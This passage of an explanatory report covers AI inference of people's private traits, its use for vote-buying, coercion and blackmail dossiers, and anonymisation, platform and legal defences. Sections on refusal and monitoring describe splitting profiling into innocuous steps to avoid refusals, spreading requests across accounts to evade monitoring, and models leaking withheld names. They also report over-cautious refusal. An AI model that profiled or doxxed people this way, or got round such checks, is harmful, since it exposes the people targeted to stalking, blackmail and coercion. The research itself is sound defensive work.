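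The judge found no proof that the offer was an illegal lottery, according to ABC News (2024), so the case did not settle whether such contracts can amount to vote buying. Techdirt's *Election Commission Says Musk Likely Broke The Law By Paying Voters* (2026) argues that Musk got away with the 2024 offer, but reports that an election commission has now found a likely violation. Wealthy people may therefore be willing to make offers that might be illegal, even if Sønderholm and colleagues are wrong about what the law allows.

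As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a case in which someone used AI to decide which voters to bribe. A careful briber would hide it, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Recent cases of alleged vote buying look much more traditional. In Armenia, authorities had prosecuted 224 people by 7 June 2026, according to *224 prosecuted over vote-buying allegations*. Politicians have little need to profile each person when they can hand out cash to a crowd. In Kenya, they ask people at meetings to queue for handouts of 200 to 1,000 shillings (roughly $1.50 to $8), Omelo reports in *Inside 'dirty money' in voter buying spree*.

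### Punishing a probable vote

Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, argue that AI has weakened the secret ballot's protection against people who act on a strong suspicion of how someone voted. They concede that a vote buyer can't use even very accurate predictions to verify that a particular person kept a promise. But an employer or landlord who dislikes a person's politics may not need proof to punish them, and can act on a high probability.

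In one example, Mary rents a flat in a building for devout Catholics. After a referendum on banning same-sex marriage, her landlord hires a data company to find out how the tenants voted. The company confirms from the voter file that Mary voted. It then analyses her online data, including progressive opinions she has posted on political forums, and reports a 92% chance that she supported same-sex marriage.

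In one version, the landlord tells the other tenants. They stop speaking to Mary and no longer offer her lifts to Mass, and she moves out after three months. In the other, the landlord tells nobody and evicts her on a pretext, such as a slightly late rent payment. Mary did vote as the company predicted, but nobody in the building knows this. Mainz and colleagues think the neighbours would treat a 92% probability much like a 99.1% probability.

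The figure itself could be badly wrong. Suppose the company built its model on the general population, half of whom support same-sex marriage, and ignored the fact that Mary lives among devout Catholics, of whom only one in ten does. The odds that she supported it should then be:

92/8 × 10/90 ≈ 1.3 : 1

That is a chance of about 56%. If the landlord evicted every tenant with the same score, almost half of them would have voted the way he wanted. He would probably never find out, and those tenants would have no way to prove how they voted.

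Mary's forum posts also make her vote easy to predict. Her landlord could have objected to the posts without knowing how she voted, and the secret ballot never protected published opinions. AI makes it easier to find such posts and link them to a tenant. Mainz and colleagues accept that the prediction would be much less certain for someone who has left few political traces.

One objection is that employment and tenancy laws, rather than the secret ballot, protect people like Mary from dismissal and eviction. Mainz and colleagues reply that these laws don't stop neighbours or relatives from shunning someone. They add that a landlord can invent a legal reason for an eviction, just as some employers dismiss pregnant women and give another excuse. They also point out that these laws don't protect voters who are neither employees nor tenants.

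The point about pretexts is the most persuasive. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* forbids threatening or coercing anyone for voting, but Mary can't complain about a motive she doesn't know. The Department of Justice says intimidation is hard to prosecute even when victims know about it, because it is often subtle and they have to testify in public against the person who frightened them. The laws still have some effect, since a landlord who orders a report on tenants' votes creates evidence that a court might see. The point about other voters is weaker. Nobody can evict a homeowner or dismiss a shopkeeper, although customers can boycott the shop.

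Mainz and colleagues show that landlords already use software to screen tenants. They don't identify any company that predicts tenants' votes for landlords, but they think such a service is easy to imagine. This makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

Punishment based on a prediction would also put more pressure on what people say than on how they vote, unless they wrongly believed their ballots were visible. If Mary's landlord could see her ballot, she could protect herself by voting the way he wanted. Since he sees only a prediction, changing her vote wouldn't help. She would have to change the data the model uses, by deleting her posts, leaving political groups or registering with another party.

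### Blackmail and public votes

The agent that compiled dossiers on volunteers for about $100 each found the kind of secrets a blackmailer could use, including a hidden affair and a relative in a psychiatric institution. Blackmailing ordinary voters would still be a poor way to win an election, because each victim has only one vote, the blackmailer can't normally check how they cast it, and any of them might go to the police.

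Members of small councils, boards and committees are more attractive targets than voters in a general election. One vote can decide the result, and a public roll call shows how each member voted, so a briber or blackmailer can check that the member complied. For example, if a nine-member town council is about to approve a building project by five votes to four, the project fails if one supporter switches sides. A rival of the developer could gain far more from that one vote than from hundreds of votes in a general election.

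AI would make it cheaper to look for a weak point. Dossiers on all nine members would cost about $900. Some 27% of the volunteers who assessed their dossiers thought that the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. If the same were true of each council member independently, the chance of finding something harmful about at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.73⁹ ≈ 94%

This overstates the risk of blackmail, because harmful information includes things like a home address, which nobody would change a vote to keep secret. The member with a secret may also be one whose vote wouldn't affect the result. Predicting which member might switch is difficult, as it was in the European Parliament. On a small council, someone who regularly attends its meetings may predict this better than any model.

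A secret vote would make it harder to check whether a member had complied, but it would also stop residents from holding their councillors to account. Secrecy also offers less protection in a small group. If a briber pays five of nine members and the proposal gets only four votes, at least one of the five must have broken the deal. Williams and colleagues think their ranked-ballot scheme is also more plausible in small organisations, such as a university choosing its governing body, where a few bought votes could change the result.

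## Can people, platforms and AI companies block the inference?

Nora can act first, because she decides what goes into her posts. But to hide where she lives or what her religion is, she has to notice which details reveal this, and most people are bad at that.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested 240 American adults. Each read four short posts from SynthPAI, the collection of invented Reddit threads, and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Every post contained clues to exactly one of these attributes. The participants recognised it 48% of the time, while random clicking would have been right 40% of the time. Only 8% got all four right, and 14% got none. They recognised clues to location 67% of the time but clues to occupation only 21%. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

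The researchers then told the participants which attribute each post revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. Their rewrites succeeded only 27.6% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple request, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced the information with placeholders and 12% when it used more general wording. Those figures exclude the 22% of posts in which Rescriber found nothing to remove, and counting these as failures lowers its success rates to about 19% and 9%. The comparison with ChatGPT is rough, because Rescriber was designed to catch explicit details such as names and the test used only 32 posts.

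Outside the study, nobody tells Nora which attribute her post reveals. If people fix only the clues they notice, and their rewrites work as often as in the study, they would protect about 13% of revealing posts (0.48 × 0.276). Some people wouldn't rewrite their posts at all, since 28% of the participants were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw.

Most people who rewrote a post to block the inference reworded it, which was the least effective method. In a sample of 124 rewrites, vague or general wording worked about twice as often as rewording. For example, a taxi driver's post mentioned driving people around. A participant changed this to giving them rides, and the model still guessed the job. When ChatGPT removed the driving altogether, the model failed to guess it. Another post described the ghost of an executed monarch in a Munich palace. ChatGPT removed the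 names of the city and the palace but left the monarch and the ornate halls, which were enough to identify Munich. A participant hid the city by turning the post into a local ghost story about an executed man.

### Why deleting names leaves clues behind

The standard way to anonymise a text is to run a program that masks names, places, organisations and dates. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a clue that such a program misses. A Reddit user wrote about walking over to see the "left shark thing" live. The comment names no place, so the program has nothing to mask. But the left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the user probably lived there. When the researchers ran Microsoft's commercial masking tool on 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4's accuracy at guessing the users' traits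 fell only from 86.7% to 66.3%.

Masking works no better against agents that can search the web. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a language model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves, so the correct identities were known. They then masked the names in 143 interviews that at least one of 12 AI set-ups had traced to the right person. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned together with a project and the years spent on it. Most people have less about themselves online, so they would be harder to find.

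### Adversarial anonymisation

Staab and colleagues propose adversarial anonymisation, which uses a language model's ability to infer traits to find the clues that need removing. One model reads the text and guesses the author's traits, with reasons. A second model receives these guesses and rewrites the passages that led to them. The first model then guesses again from the new version, without seeing the old one. The cycle continues until the guesses fail or the models reach a set number of rounds.

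Here is how two rounds might go if Nora wanted to hide her home and her religion:

| Version | Sentence | What the first model guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | First frost at 5,280 feet and it's still September, but I can't dig up the dahlias until Saturday night. | Denver, which is famously a mile high; Jewish, because she waits for the sabbath to end |
| After one round | First frost and it's still September, but I can't dig up the dahlias until the weekend. | Somewhere high or far north, perhaps Colorado or Minnesota; no guess about religion |
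| After two rounds | We've had the first frost, but I can't dig up the dahlias for a few days. | No confident guess |

The rewriting makes the advice less useful, because other gardeners would give better answers if they knew about the altitude and the early frost. A reader can also still tell that the frost came in September, because the forum shows the date of every post. Both models are given only the text, so they would miss this.

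In the tests on real Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as both rewriter and attacker, the attacker's accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. After three rounds, the attacker could still infer 46.1% of the countries but only 1.3% of the cities. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, the attacker could guess that someone who wrote about lipstick was a woman even after the rewriter had removed every direct sign of her sex. Rewriting can prevent such guesses only if it changes what the text is about.

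Fifty people rated, from 0 to 1, how well the rewritten texts kept their meaning. The average rating was 0.79 after one round of rewriting, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three, compared with 0.47 for Microsoft's masking tool, which leaves gaps in the text. The researchers estimate that five rounds with a small open model cost about $0.002 per comment. At that price, rewriting the 857 posts and comments of an average user in Du and colleagues' study would cost about $1.70.

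### When a stronger model attacks later

A published text stays the same while the models that can be used to attack it improve. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to work against a more capable attacker, or one who already knows something about the writer.

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested the method against newer models that could search the web. They used 53 of the interviews Anthropic had published about people's use of AI. An agent had already linked each of the 53 to a probable author or a small group. They anonymized the interviews in several ways and had three models try to identify the speakers again. They also measured how much useful information survived, such as what someone in a particular job had said about AI.

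| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 96% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA did better because it starts with a model that searches the web for whatever makes this particular speaker identifiable, such as an unusual project. The older method looked only for eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation. AURA then rewrites only the risky passages. The method in the last row provides a mathematical guarantee, but at the setting shown it changed so many words that the interviews became useless.

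AURA's results also depended on which model tried to identify the speakers. In the four sets of interviews that AURA had cleaned after searching for clues specific to each speaker, GPT-5.4 mini identified six or seven people per set, while Gemini 3 Flash identified two or three in two of the sets and nobody in the other two. A text that passes a test against one model therefore isn't necessarily safe from another, and much stronger models have come out since. Li and colleagues recommend testing a text against several models before publishing it and warning the people in it that some risk remains.

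Another approach is to replace true details with plausible false ones. When Wen and Li did this to their interviews, the attackers' average success fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also lead an agent to name an innocent stranger. And if Nora claimed to live in Ohio, she would get gardening advice for Ohio. Deleting revealing passages instead gave almost the same protection, reducing the attackers' success to 35.1%. Wen and Li found these passages with a small model trained on records of earlier attacks.

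*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) proposes adding text designed to make the attacking model refuse the task. An attacker who notices the text could delete it or try another model.

Writing style can also help a model identify an author. A reader of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Claude Opus 4.7 had reliably recognised unpublished text by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Another reader suggested having a model paraphrase everything in its own style. That might hide a writer's habits, but it wouldn't hide revealing details in the text, such as a mention of the left shark.

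### Hidden profiles, deleted posts and copies

A forum can make people's posts harder to collect. Since 2025 Reddit has let users hide posts and comments from their profile pages, according to heise online's *Reddit users can now hide posts and comments in their profile*. They can hide all of them or only those in chosen communities, but not single posts. If Nora hid hers, a casual reader who clicked on her username would no longer see everything she has written in one place. But the posts would stay visible in the communities where she wrote them, as Nerds Chalk's *Reddit Adds Option to Hide Posts and Comments from Your Profile* notes, so a patient reader or a program could still collect them. Moderators can also see a user's full history for up to 28 days after the user posts in their community, according to Neowin's *You can now hide your Reddit posts and comments from your profile*.

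Many people delete posts instead. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, studied three popular forums for advice on personal problems and found that users deleted roughly half of their submissions, mostly within a week. Some of the 30 users he interviewed wanted to hide their posts from people who might look at their profile. Deletion does that, but it doesn't hide a post from anyone who has a copy, and public archives hold copies of a great many Reddit posts. A free browser add-on uses one of these archives to put hidden and deleted posts back on the page. The comments in Staab and colleagues' test data were also in several public collections already. Deleting a post therefore protects Nora only if she does it before an archive copies the post, and she can't easily tell whether one has.

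Reddit has also tried to restrict the copying. In August 2025 it said AI companies had been taking its data from the Internet Archive's copies, and that it would block the Archive from all of Reddit except the home page, according to a report quoted by Willison (2025). This would stop AI companies from getting future posts through the Archive, but it doesn't remove existing copies. Historians and journalists also lose a public record of what people wrote. Reddit has commercial reasons, too, for controlling who gets its data.

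Lermen and colleagues recommend limiting how quickly a program can download posts. Such limits would hinder someone searching tens of thousands of accounts much more than someone interested only in Nora. AutoProfiler downloads posts in batches of ten, so an account with 857 posts takes about 86 requests. Spread over a day, that is one request every 17 minutes, which looks no different from an ordinary reader's activity.

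### How far AI models refuse

AI companies could train their models to refuse to identify or profile people. To test whether models refuse, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, built 60 pairs of small tables. In each pair, one table was anonymous, the other identified its ten people, and exactly one person appeared in both. The researchers gave each pair to three models with three different requests: a harmless analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more; a search for anyone who appeared in both tables; and a search for one particular customer. They then repeated the test with an instruction to protect privacy. The table shows how often each model linked the right person's two records, without and with that instruction.

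| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

Without the instruction, the models mostly did as users asked, and Claude often identified the person even when nobody asked it to. The instruction worked well, but it made Claude overcautious. In the third task, which the researchers framed as fraud detection, Claude's success at the legitimate part fell from 99% to 45%, while GPT-5's fell only from 87% to 82%.

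The people in these tables were invented, but models don't always refuse when the people are real. None of the models refused to identify the speakers in Li and colleagues' 53 real interviews, and neither did the coding agent that matched Georgia voters to ballots. *MultiPriv* found that refusal rates among models that read images varied widely with the model, the kind of information and the language of the request, so a snooper can look for a combination that gets an answer.

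A model may also withhold a name it has already found. When Wen and Li told their agents to protect privacy, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But when an agent withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results 37% of the time, and the agent still described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details 58% of the time. Anyone who can read the agent's search record may therefore learn who the person is. The instruction also had little effect on some models, and Llama 4 Maverick became slightly more accurate. Whoever builds an app writes its instructions, so a company that wants to profile people can leave this one out.

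### Harmless steps and account monitoring

Refusal works only if a model can recognise what it is being asked to do. Lermen and colleagues' system did not need a single request asking who was behind an account, because it split the work into steps such as summarising posts and comparing descriptions. These steps resemble requests that recruiters, market researchers and librarians make every day. If a model refused to summarise strangers' posts to avoid helping stalkers, it would also be useless to forum moderators.

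An AI company can look for suspicious patterns across many requests. If one account summarises the histories of 5,000 strangers and then compares each summary with lists of named people, the pattern is suspicious even though each step is ordinary. Monitoring could catch a careless operation, but it is less effective against someone who spreads the work over several accounts or companies, or who has a single target and may need only a few dozen requests. It would also flag journalists and fraud investigators, whose work looks the same. To detect the pattern, the company also has to analyse its customers' conversations, which often contain more private information than the posts it is trying to protect.

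Companies can also set rules about what customers may do. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. *what does privacy mean now*, a blog post critical of the department, reports that the department responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a form of embargo. OpenAI then took over the contract and presented itself as having secured promises from the department that Anthropic had not, which the blogger doesn't believe. One company's rule can't stop a customer who is able to go to another company, but it can cause delay and make the request public, as it did here.

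### What open-weight models change

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately, so no company can see the requests or close the user's account. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used such open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Each of the five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the 822 people. Withholding a finished tool, such as Paleka and colleagues' profiling agent, therefore protects people only until somebody else builds one from public parts.

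An open model still benefits greatly from a search engine, though, and search companies can monitor their customers or limit their use. Without web search, the share of interviews for which the model offered a name with high confidence fell from 39.4% to 12.3% for Kimi K3 and from 35.2% to 5.6% for GLM-5.3 Flash. But three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without the web, from what they had learned in training.

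Open models also help defenders. Li and colleagues found that AURA worked about as well with the open Qwen 3.5 models as with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Someone with a suitable computer could therefore do most of the cleaning at home, without sending the original text to an AI company.

### Can concealment last?

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that people will lose most of their ability to hide such facts. AI makes it easier to record what people do, search the records and draw conclusions from them. The essay, whose author is gay, uses sexual orientation as an example. In 2018 a neural network told gay and straight people apart in dating photos about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for human judges. The sample contained equal numbers of each. Critics thought the network had mainly picked up on choices such as hairstyle.

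The author writes that once a society can easily discover such a fact, it can accept the people concerned, exclude them or pretend not to know. The American military's old "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" policy was a pretence. Laws that require employers to ignore a job applicant's race are also, in a way, a pretence. The author concedes that these laws are valuable but doubts that pretence can last. Governments will want the technology to use against terrorists and rival powers, and lesser uses will follow. The essay therefore recommends preparing for a world with fewer secrets. Legislators should change laws that work only because the police rarely enforce them, such as unrealistic speed limits. Somebody should watch the people who run the surveillance, and everybody should start behaving as though others can see them.

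Several commenters on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* disagreed with it. One questioned the weakest step in its argument, that using a technology against terrorists would remove the legal barriers to using it for anything else. Another wanted to keep some "sand in the gears" of government, because an efficient state is dangerous when it is wrong. A third pointed out that dissidents often have to organise in secret until there are enough of them to be safe, so advice to act as if watched suits a repressive government. The advice also comes too late for anything people have already posted. *Preparing for Less Privacy*, an earlier essay that recommends making more of one's life public, accepts that working to protect privacy may be worthwhile for those who fear lasting totalitarianism or the suppression of unpopular ideas.

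Defences can also be useful without being perfect. Anonymous data used to be fairly safe because identifying people was laborious, as Ko and colleagues note, so a defence that brings back part of that cost can still protect many people. Suppose a fraudster earns V from each correct profile, a share s of profiles are correct, and each attempt costs C. Then:

average profit per attempt = s × V − C

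Suppose a fraudster earns $1 from each correct profile and pays 59 cents per attempt, which is what Du and colleagues paid to profile a Twitter account. If 90% of the profiles are correct, the fraudster makes 31 cents per attempt. If better anonymisation halves that share to 45%, the fraudster loses 14 cents per attempt and has no reason to profile anyone. But if the cost then falls to 10 cents, the fraudster makes 35 cents per attempt, more than at the start. The defences therefore have to improve about as fast as profiling gets cheaper.

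By the same calculation, raising the cost of a search does least for people whom someone is determined to find. A violent former partner who would pay thousands of dollars to find one woman won't stop because the search costs $30 instead of $16. Greater tolerance wouldn't help her either. It can protect people from harm caused by others' disapproval, as it has for many gay Americans, but an abuser who learns her address is dangerous however tolerant everyone else is.

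## What does the law forbid, and what new rules are proposed?

Privacy law mostly governs records. In many places Nora can ask a shop what data it holds about her, correct a wrong address and have the file deleted. But if a model guesses from her gardening posts that she is Jewish, it creates new information from posts that were lawfully public, and nobody has collected her religion from her. The guess may last only as long as it takes someone to read a chatbot's answer. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, points out that the rights to see, correct and delete data assume that someone can find the data. Nobody can locate the part of a model that lets it guess Nora's religion.

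### Guesses as sensitive data in the EU

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing "personal data revealing" someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or data about their health or sex life, unless an exception applies. For example, an organisation can process this data if the person explicitly consents, and a party can keep records of its own members. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, so a neighbour who asks a chatbot about Nora out of curiosity doesn't break its rules unless the neighbour publishes the answer.

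The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2022 that Article 9 covers sensitive facts that can be inferred from data, even if the data don't state them (case C-184/20). The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that made heads of publicly funded bodies declare their interests, including their partner's name. The state's ethics commission put the declarations online. Readers can usually work out someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the court held that publishing the names counted as processing special category data. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the ruling extends to any personal data that may indirectly reveal political views, religion or health.

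IAPP's *A view from Brussels* raises the question of where this reasoning stops, which language models make harder to answer. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* concludes from this and later rulings that data is sensitive if a sensitive trait could merely be inferred from it. If so, the category grows as models improve, until it includes most of what people write, and even a gardening forum would need an Article 9 exception to host its users' posts. Regulators are unlikely to go that far. The rule is easier to apply to a company that actually draws the inference, as Austria's postal service did.

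From 2017, Austrian Post used an algorithm to estimate people's "party affinities", meaning how likely each person was to be interested in a particular party's election advertising. It scored about 2.2 million people without their consent and sold some of the scores, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*. The company's privacy staff had decided that the scores weren't personal data, so they never asked whether Article 9 of the GDPR applied. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, found this grossly negligent, but counted the internal review in the company's favour when setting the fine.

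Other Austrian courts had already treated a probability as information about a person. One reasoned that the scores affected individuals because some people received a party's marketing and others didn't, as BDK Advokati's *Austria* reports. The Austrian Supreme Court held that a score attributes a political opinion to the person, according to CMS (2023). On that reasoning, the law covers wrong guesses as well as right ones.

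The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The data protection authority fined Austrian Post €18 million in October 2019. A court threw the fine out, then reinstated it at €16 million after an appeal. In July 2026 it was cut to €13 million, or about €5.90 for each person profiled. A fine of that size would deter a company earning €1 per profile only if the company expected to be caught more than about one time in six.

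One man on the list sued because the algorithm had linked him to a party he wanted nothing to do with. In *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), the Court of Justice decided that a person must show some harm from a breach to get compensation, although the harm needn't be serious. Most people never learn that a company has guessed their politics, so few will be able to show harm.

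The courts read narrowly Article 9's exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", which a persuader might rely on to use political views that people have published themselves. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his homosexuality at a public event. The Court of Justice held that this didn't allow Meta to use other data about his orientation to choose adverts for him. Spain passed a law that let parties collect political opinions from websites, but its Constitutional Court struck that down in 2019.

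The GDPR also covers a guess about a person, but not the general knowledge used to make it. In a dispute over a credit score, Austria's top administrative court ruled that the abstract statistics behind a named person's score, unlike the score itself, fall outside the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. By the same logic, Nora could demand to see a company's guess about her religion, but she would have no claim over the general patterns a model has learned about who avoids the internet on Saturdays.

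### Political adverts in the EU

The European Union has a separate regulation on political advertising, number 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025 (Osborne Clarke, 2024). Its preamble lists "inferred personal data" among the data advertisers use to target voters (text reproduced by Europalov, 2024). An advertiser may use personal data to target an online political advert only if it collected the data from the person and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the advertiser can't profile people using special category data.

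These conditions rule out most of the methods in the inference research. Posts scraped from Reddit and data brokers' files don't count as coming from the person. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message. An advertiser that targets people lawfully has to tell them which groups it targeted, what kinds of data it used and whether AI was involved. Researchers and journalists can ask for the same information. If a campaign ever sends millions of different adverts, these disclosures would let outsiders see more than the one message each voter gets.

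The targeting rules apply only online. A campaign that uses guesses about voters to decide which doors to knock on is subject to the GDPR instead. A campaign's own persuasive chatbot probably counts as advertising, because the definition includes messages a party produces in-house.

Google and Meta responded by ending all political advertising on their platforms in the EU. This removed untargeted adverts as well as targeted ones, so new parties with little money lost a cheap way to reach voters. Critics cited in the encyclopaedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* also object that the definition of a political advert is too broad. It may cover adverts from a charity that campaigns on abortion or domestic violence whenever a parliament is considering a law on the subject.

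### The AI Act's bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, including systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the techniques distort people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. If a campaign guesses that Nora is pregnant and sends her a true message about the local maternity ward, the ban probably doesn't apply. A false story about the ward would be more likely to fall under it, but a regulator would still have to argue that voting differently because of a lie is a significant harm. Another ban protects people whose age, disability or poverty makes them vulnerable, but it has a similar harm requirement.

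The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation is clearer. Nobody may use a system that sorts individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their politics, religion, race or sexual orientation. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that analyses faces in social media photos to guess people's politics and send them political messages. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data. It applies if a model guesses from Nora's face that she is Jewish, but if the model guesses this from her surname or posting hours, only the GDPR restricts it.

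### What the Digital Omnibus changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws that it said would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Act part is already law. It bans apps that produce fake nude images and postpones the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Neither change loosens the bans on manipulation or biometric inference. But the Act classes AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so developers of such systems now have until December 2027 to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

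The GDPR part is still under negotiation. A leaked early draft would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, which would have undone the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal. It kept a narrower definition of personal data, under which a pseudonymous post might not count as personal for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the writer. This change would help companies less if writers are easy to identify. An AI agent can sometimes identify the person behind an account for a few dollars, so a company can't easily argue that it couldn't reasonably identify "fernhouse".

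On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position, set out in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data but make it easier to train AI on such data. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) says this weakens data protection, and the Austrian privacy group noyb (2026) calls it a massive loophole for AI companies. The Commission's version would let developers keep sensitive data that they can't reasonably remove from a training set, provided they stop it from appearing in a model's answers. This would help companies that train models, but it wouldn't let anyone compile a list of voters' likely parties. The member states now have to agree a text with the European Parliament.

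### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protections depend on the state. California's law is unusual because it explicitly counts inferences about someone's preferences, attitudes or behaviour as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that businesses must show people these inferences on request, even if the business drew them from public records. However, the law's general right to delete covers only information a business collected from the person, which arguably excludes inferences.

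American state laws restrict guesses about people's health more than guesses about their votes. Colorado's privacy rules require consent for many "sensitive data inferences", such as conclusions about religion, health or sexual orientation. Neither Colorado's list nor California's list of sensitive information includes political opinions. Washington's health data law explicitly covers health information that a company infers from unrelated data, including by algorithm. A shop there would generally need a customer's consent to infer from her purchases that she was pregnant.

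California also runs a deletion system for data brokers. Since January 2026 residents have been able to make a single request that goes to every registered broker, and since August brokers have had to collect the requests and act on them at least every 45 days. They must delete inferences as well as the underlying data. But they may keep information from public records, including voter registrations, and deletion doesn't retrieve copies they have already sold. In slides for a meeting of the state's privacy agency, Bowman and Dwyer (2026) describe how some brokers supply federal agencies through other vendors rather than directly, which makes it harder to find out who has a copy.

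Elsewhere, people have to contact each broker separately. Reporters found that some brokers had hidden their opt-out pages from search engines, and Senator Maggie Hassan opened an investigation. According to The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026), her investigation estimated that identity theft from breaches at brokers had cost consumers $20 billion. Large brokers have promised to make opting out easier.

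States also decide who can get the voter file. Michigan sells it to anyone for non-commercial purposes, while New Hampshire sells it to candidates and political committees but refuses researchers and non-profit groups, according to the 2021 paper by Sønderholm and colleagues. New Hampshire's rule keeps the file from the people most likely to study how campaigns use it. A political party could easily afford every state's list, which would cost an estimated $136,671, or less than a tenth of a cent per voter. Rules on use are hard to enforce once a buyer has the file, and federal appeals courts disagree about how far states may restrict access.

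### Bills in Congress

The SECURE Data Act, a 2026 Republican bill, would set a single national privacy standard. At a House hearing in June, supporters complained that companies have to follow 22 different state laws, IANS reports in *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Opponents said the bill would replace stronger state laws and, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*, favour companies over consumers. This matters for inference because a national standard could override California's rule on profiles without replacing it with anything as strong.

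Another bill would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*. It would cover Nora's question about morning sickness if she asked a chatbot, but not if she asked a gardening forum. Ogbogu sees more promise in the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which recognises that inferred information can harm people as much as collected information can.

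Other proposals concern the government's own purchases of personal data. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they seize someone's location history, but agencies can buy the same data from a broker. The Brennan Center (2026) reports that the Defense Department bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. A buyer can guess those users' religion without a model. Scott writes in *Government AI is coming for your data* that the government's dispute with Anthropic was partly about using AI to analyse such commercial data in bulk, including Americans' locations and web browsing.

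Campaigners tried to attach a warrant requirement to the renewal of Section 702, a surveillance law aimed at foreigners abroad. Ruiz (2026) warned in April, in *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant*, that Congress was about to miss the opportunity. California's attorney general and others have also asked Congress to close the loophole because the data can expose people's political activity (*Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance*). A warrant rule would restrain the police and intelligence agencies but not private buyers.

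### A consultant with 10,000 names

Suppose a campaign consultant has a list of 10,000 named people and their public posts. The consultant asks a language model to guess which party each person supports, then saves the answers in a spreadsheet.

The spreadsheet would almost certainly be illegal in Austria as soon as it existed. Each guess assigns a political opinion to a named person, as Austrian Post's scores did, and none of the 10,000 people has consented. If 1,500 of them state their party in their profiles, the consultant could argue, perhaps successfully, that they manifestly made their politics public, but the other 8,500 have only left clues. The exception for a party's own members doesn't cover strangers. At Austrian Post's rate per person, the fine would be about €59,000, although regulators set fines according to turnover and the seriousness of the breach, not at a fixed amount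 per person.

Targeting any of these people with online adverts would also breach the advertising regulation. This includes the 1,500 declared supporters, because they didn't give the consultant their data or agree to its use for political advertising. The AI Act would be relevant only if the consultant had used their faces.

In Colorado the consultant could start with the voter file, which anyone can request. It lists a party for roughly half of the state's voters, so the consultant would need the model only for the other 5,000 or so, who are registered as unaffiliated. The model is likely to predict their votes least accurately.

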